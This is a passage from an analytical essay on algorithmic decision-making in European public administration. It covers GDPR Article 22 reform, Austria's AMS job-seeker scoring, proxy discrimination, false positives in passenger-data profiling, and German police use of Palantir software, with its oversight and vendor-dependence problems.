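The United Kingdom has already gone further. Rijo writes that since 5 February 2026, UK law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data.

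EU governments were less keen on the Commission's idea. Their first draft compromise, from February 2026, appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed on their common position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's (2026) overview, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions no change to Article 22. This is consistent with the February draft but doesn't prove that the governments left the article unchanged.

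The omnibus debate on Verfassungsblog has also covered a separate part of the package, which amends the AI Act and is already law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers those changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much, so she approaches the reform from the opposite side to EDRi.

Parliament has yet to adopt its position on the data protection part, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reported on 23 November that the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped for a position in the first quarter of 2027. An adviser to one member of Parliament expected Parliament's talks to run past February. As of December 2026, the version of Article 22 that the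 CJEU interpreted in the SCHUFA case therefore still applies.

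## When does prediction discriminate, and who can check it?

In 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to rate unemployed people much as SCHUFA rates borrowers. From 2019 its software would sort them into groups with good, medium and poor chances of finding work. From 2020 the AMS wanted to spend most of its support money on the medium group, where it expected the spending to have the most effect.

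The software lowered the rating of every woman. It lowered the rating further for women with children to care for, but not for men with children to care for, because the developers had found no statistical effect on men's chances. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2018), in *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* ("Can Algorithms Discriminate?"), used the plan to show why bans on discrimination only partly apply to such software.

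### Direct, indirect and proxy discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected feature such as sex or origin. If a job seeker loses her training course because of a deduction for being a woman, that is direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others without good reason.

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment through a neutral-looking feature that correlates with a protected one, and it is usually a form of indirect discrimination. If the AMS had removed sex from its model and lowered the rating of part-time workers instead, it would still have marked down mainly women, who are overrepresented in part-time work. Software that searches for correlations can find such features without anyone intending it.

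The head of the AMS replied that the model only showed the disadvantages women already face, and that an agency which ignores them cannot direct its support properly. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann accept part of this, since nobody can fight discrimination without first seeing it. But a woman denied support because of her rating will find it even harder to get a job, which helps make the prediction true.

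Bans on discrimination apply only once someone suffers a disadvantage, and the rating alone may not be one. A deduction that moved a woman from the good group to the medium group would have improved her access to support, while one that moved her from medium to poor would have reduced it. The two authors therefore object to the rating itself, whatever the adviser later decides.

They argue that attributing group characteristics to a person already interferes with informational self-determination. The danger in the 1983 census case was that the state would combine many details about one person. The AMS software would instead draw conclusions about a woman from other people's data, and she could do little to correct those conclusions. She would have to show her adviser that she differs from the statistics, without knowing how the software had weighed her data.

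The 2023 judgment on police data partly supports this argument, because it treats new knowledge gained through analysis as a possible separate interference. But an interference can be justified, and the authors concede that a welfare state has strong reasons to distribute scarce money efficiently. They suggest that the law could ban statistical analysis in areas especially prone to discrimination, as it already bans insurance prices based on sex, and perhaps extend the ban to proxies. A complete ban would make it harder to see whether women receive less help. Keeping sex out of the rating but still recording it for checks would be enough.

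### What became of the Austrian system

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that it did not breach the GDPR, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*. The ruling came too late to save the project, because the AMS had already had to delete all the data, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

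The judges found that advisers made the decisions themselves. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists their reasons: advisers received training, always interviewed the job seeker first, and could correct the rating. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann had predicted in 2018 that Article 22 would hardly help job seekers, because advisers would be making the decisions. They also feared that advisers would follow the software. The court's reasons show that advisers were free to depart from the rating, but not how often they would have done so when they were busy. Compliance with the GDPR also doesn't settle whether the deduction for women breached equality law.

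### Why prediction produces false suspicion

Security agencies use predictions to look for suspects among people who have done nothing to attract attention. An EU directive requires national units to check passenger name records, the data that airlines collect with each booking, against police databases and "pre-determined criteria". These criteria are search profiles for finding offenders unknown to the police. In *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but limited how the units may use it.

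Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula explain in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The Court feared that such systems are too opaque for people to defend themselves against the results. Thönnes and Vavoula say the exact scope of the ban is debatable. A model that learns during development and then stays fixed may fall outside it.

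The criteria must not discriminate, directly or indirectly. An address, for example, can serve as a proxy for religion or ethnic origin. The criteria must include exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and the units must review them regularly. Staff must check matches manually, following clear and precise rules, and their conclusion takes precedence over the software's. People affected must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court.

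The judges acknowledged the "fairly substantial number" of false positives (people the system wrongly flags) but did not say how many would be too many. They also ignored the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 of 100 million passengers a year are serious offenders. The software flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else.

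| Passengers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 offenders | 900 | 100 |
| 99,999,000 others | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

Only 900 of the 100,899 people flagged, about 0.9%, are offenders. For every offender it flags, the software flags about 111 innocent people. In general, if *p* is the share of offenders, *s* the share of them the software catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the share of correct flags is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, even a very small *f* produces mostly false alarms. For half the flags in this example to be correct, the software could flag only about one in every 111,000 innocent passengers.

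If the police already have facts that narrow the search to 10,000 people, including the 1,000 offenders, software with the same error rates flags 900 offenders and nine innocent people. This is a practical argument for intervention thresholds, which the German Constitutional Court derived from fundamental rights.

Between 29 August 2018 and 31 March 2019, staff at Germany's BKA manually checked about 94,000 automatic passenger matches and found only 277 correct, or 0.3%, according to *Algorithmic Policing*, an explainer from AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated systems. The figure shows how much depends on the people who check the matches. It does not show how well the profiles predict crime, because the explainer does not separate database matches from profile matches.

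The authorities can fairly reply that the manual check worked, because staff discarded the wrong matches. But Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials can properly examine thousands of false matches. People tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, and recent studies suggest that they agree more readily with results that fit their prejudices. The human check could then itself cause discrimination, if a reviewer dismissed most false matches but kept those that concern an unpopular minority.

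### What German police software predicts

"Predictive policing" can mean estimating where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Singelnstein (2025), in *Neue Gesichter sozialer Kontrolle* ("New Faces of Social Control"), describes how the German police do both, and distinguishes these practices from the automated analysis of police records.

Most German programs that predict where crime will happen cover only burglary. Every day, police enter the location, time, loot and method of recent break-ins, and the software calculates which residential areas face a higher risk of repeat offences. Enthusiasm has faded, and some states have dropped their programs or never got beyond a trial.

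Since 2015, the BKA has been developing RADAR, a system for assessing people, first for Islamist terrorism and later for other forms of extremism. Officers award points for risk factors and assign each person to a category. Similar programs cover domestic violence and young repeat offenders. Officers in each state classify several hundred people as high-risk by hand.

Gotham is among the software that links existing records. Singelnstein wrote in 2025 that automated analysis was still limited to police data and had not yet merged with predictions about individuals, mainly because of data protection. His account is credible because he represents people who are suing over Gotham, and showing that it predicts who will offend would help their case. He does expect automated analysis and individual predictions to merge.

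Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, goes further in heise online's *Police Data Analysis*, calling systems like Gotham "extremely complex predictive policing". The public evidence from Germany doesn't support this if she means that Gotham scores how likely a person is to offend. She also warned DW that even people who file a complaint can attract police attention. That can happen without such scoring, because linking records is enough, as with the burglary witness.

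### Control before there is a danger

Singelnstein and Dankenbring warn that the standard for state intervention could change fundamentally if police control begins ever earlier. Singelnstein's 2025 article explains how this might lead to discrimination. Criminal law responds to an act, and traditional police law to a situation in which harm is likely. Newer methods target people considered dangerous, then places, and eventually social profiles that have little connection to any particular harm. The less officers have to base a decision on, he argues, the more room they have to rely on irrelevant criteria such as origin or class.

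Software trained on police knowledge could also carry over earlier bias. If officers stopped one group more often, the data would contain more about that group. Singelnstein's argument is plausible, but it is a general theory covering many techniques, from weapons bans in certain areas to upload filters, and he does not measure discrimination by Gotham.

The 2023 judgment limits this shift by requiring at least an identifiable danger before the police may carry out a serious analysis. But in her statement on the Lower Saxony bill, Pfeffer pointed out that the software also helps officers decide whether there is a danger. It can combine scattered records into grounds for suspicion within moments, so the police can reach the same legal threshold more easily.

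### Evidence of discrimination

In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* ("Ducking the Questions of the Digital Age"), Rohrbach (2026) argues that the bills to give the BKA and the federal police automated data analysis leave important questions unanswered about protection from discrimination, human control and effective legal remedies. She warns that officers looking for specific information could end up searching a much larger body of data.

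Other laws may already cover some of this. The EU directive on data protection in policing bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religious belief. According to Pfeffer, the general data protection laws already implement the directive's requirements, so police acts need not repeat them. That weakens Rohrbach's objection where discrimination is direct. The argument is less convincing for an address or a chance contact, which are not sensitive data in themselves. The CJEU read the passenger data rules as covering indirect discrimination too, but that judgment concerned airline bookings, and a police officer in Hesse would have to infer that the same applies to police data analysis.

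AlgorithmWatch's strongest German example is Berlin's designated crime hotspots, where officers may stop and check people without suspicion. AlgorithmWatch says these hotspots tend to be where minorities live and work. More checks lead to more recorded offences, which seem to confirm that the area is dangerous. The group also cites an EU survey in which 33% of respondents of African descent in Germany reported arbitrary police checks in the previous five years. Biased checks would produce biased data, but the survey did not test any software.

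AlgorithmWatch itself says that nobody can fully analyse the bias in these systems, because the police publish too little about how they work. Its *Automating Injustice* adds that the authorities develop, test or run many of the controversial systems without an adequate legal basis. Statewatch's European report, *New technology, old injustice*, also covers Germany, but an AlgorithmWatch researcher did the German part, so it offers little independent confirmation. Wahl (2025) summarises the Statewatch report in *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*.

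The authorities have not supplied the missing evidence. Hesse's assurance that its police searched only when they suspected an offence does not show who comes under suspicion. In 2020 Interior Minister Horst Seehofer stopped a planned national study on racism in the police. The available evidence therefore supports Rohrbach's call for safeguards better than it supports a claim that Gotham discriminates.

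### Who can check the software?

In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* ("The New DNA of Police Law"), Pfeffer (2026) again classes police analysis tools as usually high-risk under the AI Act. The Act bans predictions that someone will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that only supports a human assessment is not banned, and Pfeffer concluded that the Lower Saxony bill did not aim at banned predictions. AI that the police use to profile people or assess their risk of offending usually counts as high-risk instead.

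High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, logs and effective human oversight. Before using such a system, the police must also assess how it would affect fundamental rights. A force that puts its own name on a product, as Hesse did with hessenDATA, takes on the manufacturer's duties as well. It must check that the previous provider complied and then comply itself, which is difficult without Palantir's cooperation.

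These checks will come late. According to *The National Law Review*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In February 2026, before the amendment, Pfeffer also mentioned a transition period until 2 August 2030. When police forces register their systems, only the European Commission and the market surveillance authorities can see the entries, so journalists and people under suspicion have no access to them.

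Parliaments could ask the government instead. But Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* ("Ignorance Is No Defence Against Responsibility"), argues that ministers' responsibility to parliament is only formal unless the executive understands how its software works. The argument rests on democracy and the separation of powers, so it holds even if no fundamental right is affected. Reading source code would help a minister less, though, than knowing which databases the software links, how it ranks results and how often officers find those results wrong.

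Lawmakers seem to be going ahead without such answers. Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia amended their police laws in November 2025 to allow or expand the use of Palantir software. *Patchwork Policing*, which Verfassungsblog published a month later, criticised legislatures for extending AI powers step by step without a coherent concept.

### Dependence on private vendors

Police IT has grown over decades and is hard to search, so a ready-made platform is attractive. Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026) warns that police who adopt one can come to depend on the vendor, its technology and everything built around it. AlgorithmWatch notes that other states can buy Palantir's software through Bavaria's framework contract without a new tender.

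Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data protection commissioner until 2024, argues that such systems move power from citizens to the state, and from the democratically controlled state to private companies (Kelber 2026, *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, "Transparent Citizens, Dependent State"). He calls for open systems that independent experts can check and that are subject only to European law. Pfeffer reports that Germany's data protection authorities similarly said in September 2025 that the police can usually keep control of their data only if the provider is based in the European Economic Area, and that the software must be open enough to allow a switch.

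Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* ("A New Operating System of the State"), argue that proprietary software is a problem whatever country the vendor comes from, because it changes police work from within. It makes the work more efficient but can also remove bureaucratic friction that helps to control state power. For instance, an officer who has to ask another department for a file must give a reason and can be refused. Mühlhoff (2026), in *A New Operating System of the State*, a short English summary, adds that private platforms also shape which information the authorities see, which can gradually erode purpose limitation and democratic accountability.

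A European vendor would reduce the risk that a foreign government gains access to German police data, but the vendor could still keep its code secret and make switching expensive. Open software would solve more of the problem, because outsiders could examine it. Even a fully open program, though, would remove obstacles to sharing data between departments, and only rules that limit access and require written reasons could restore them.
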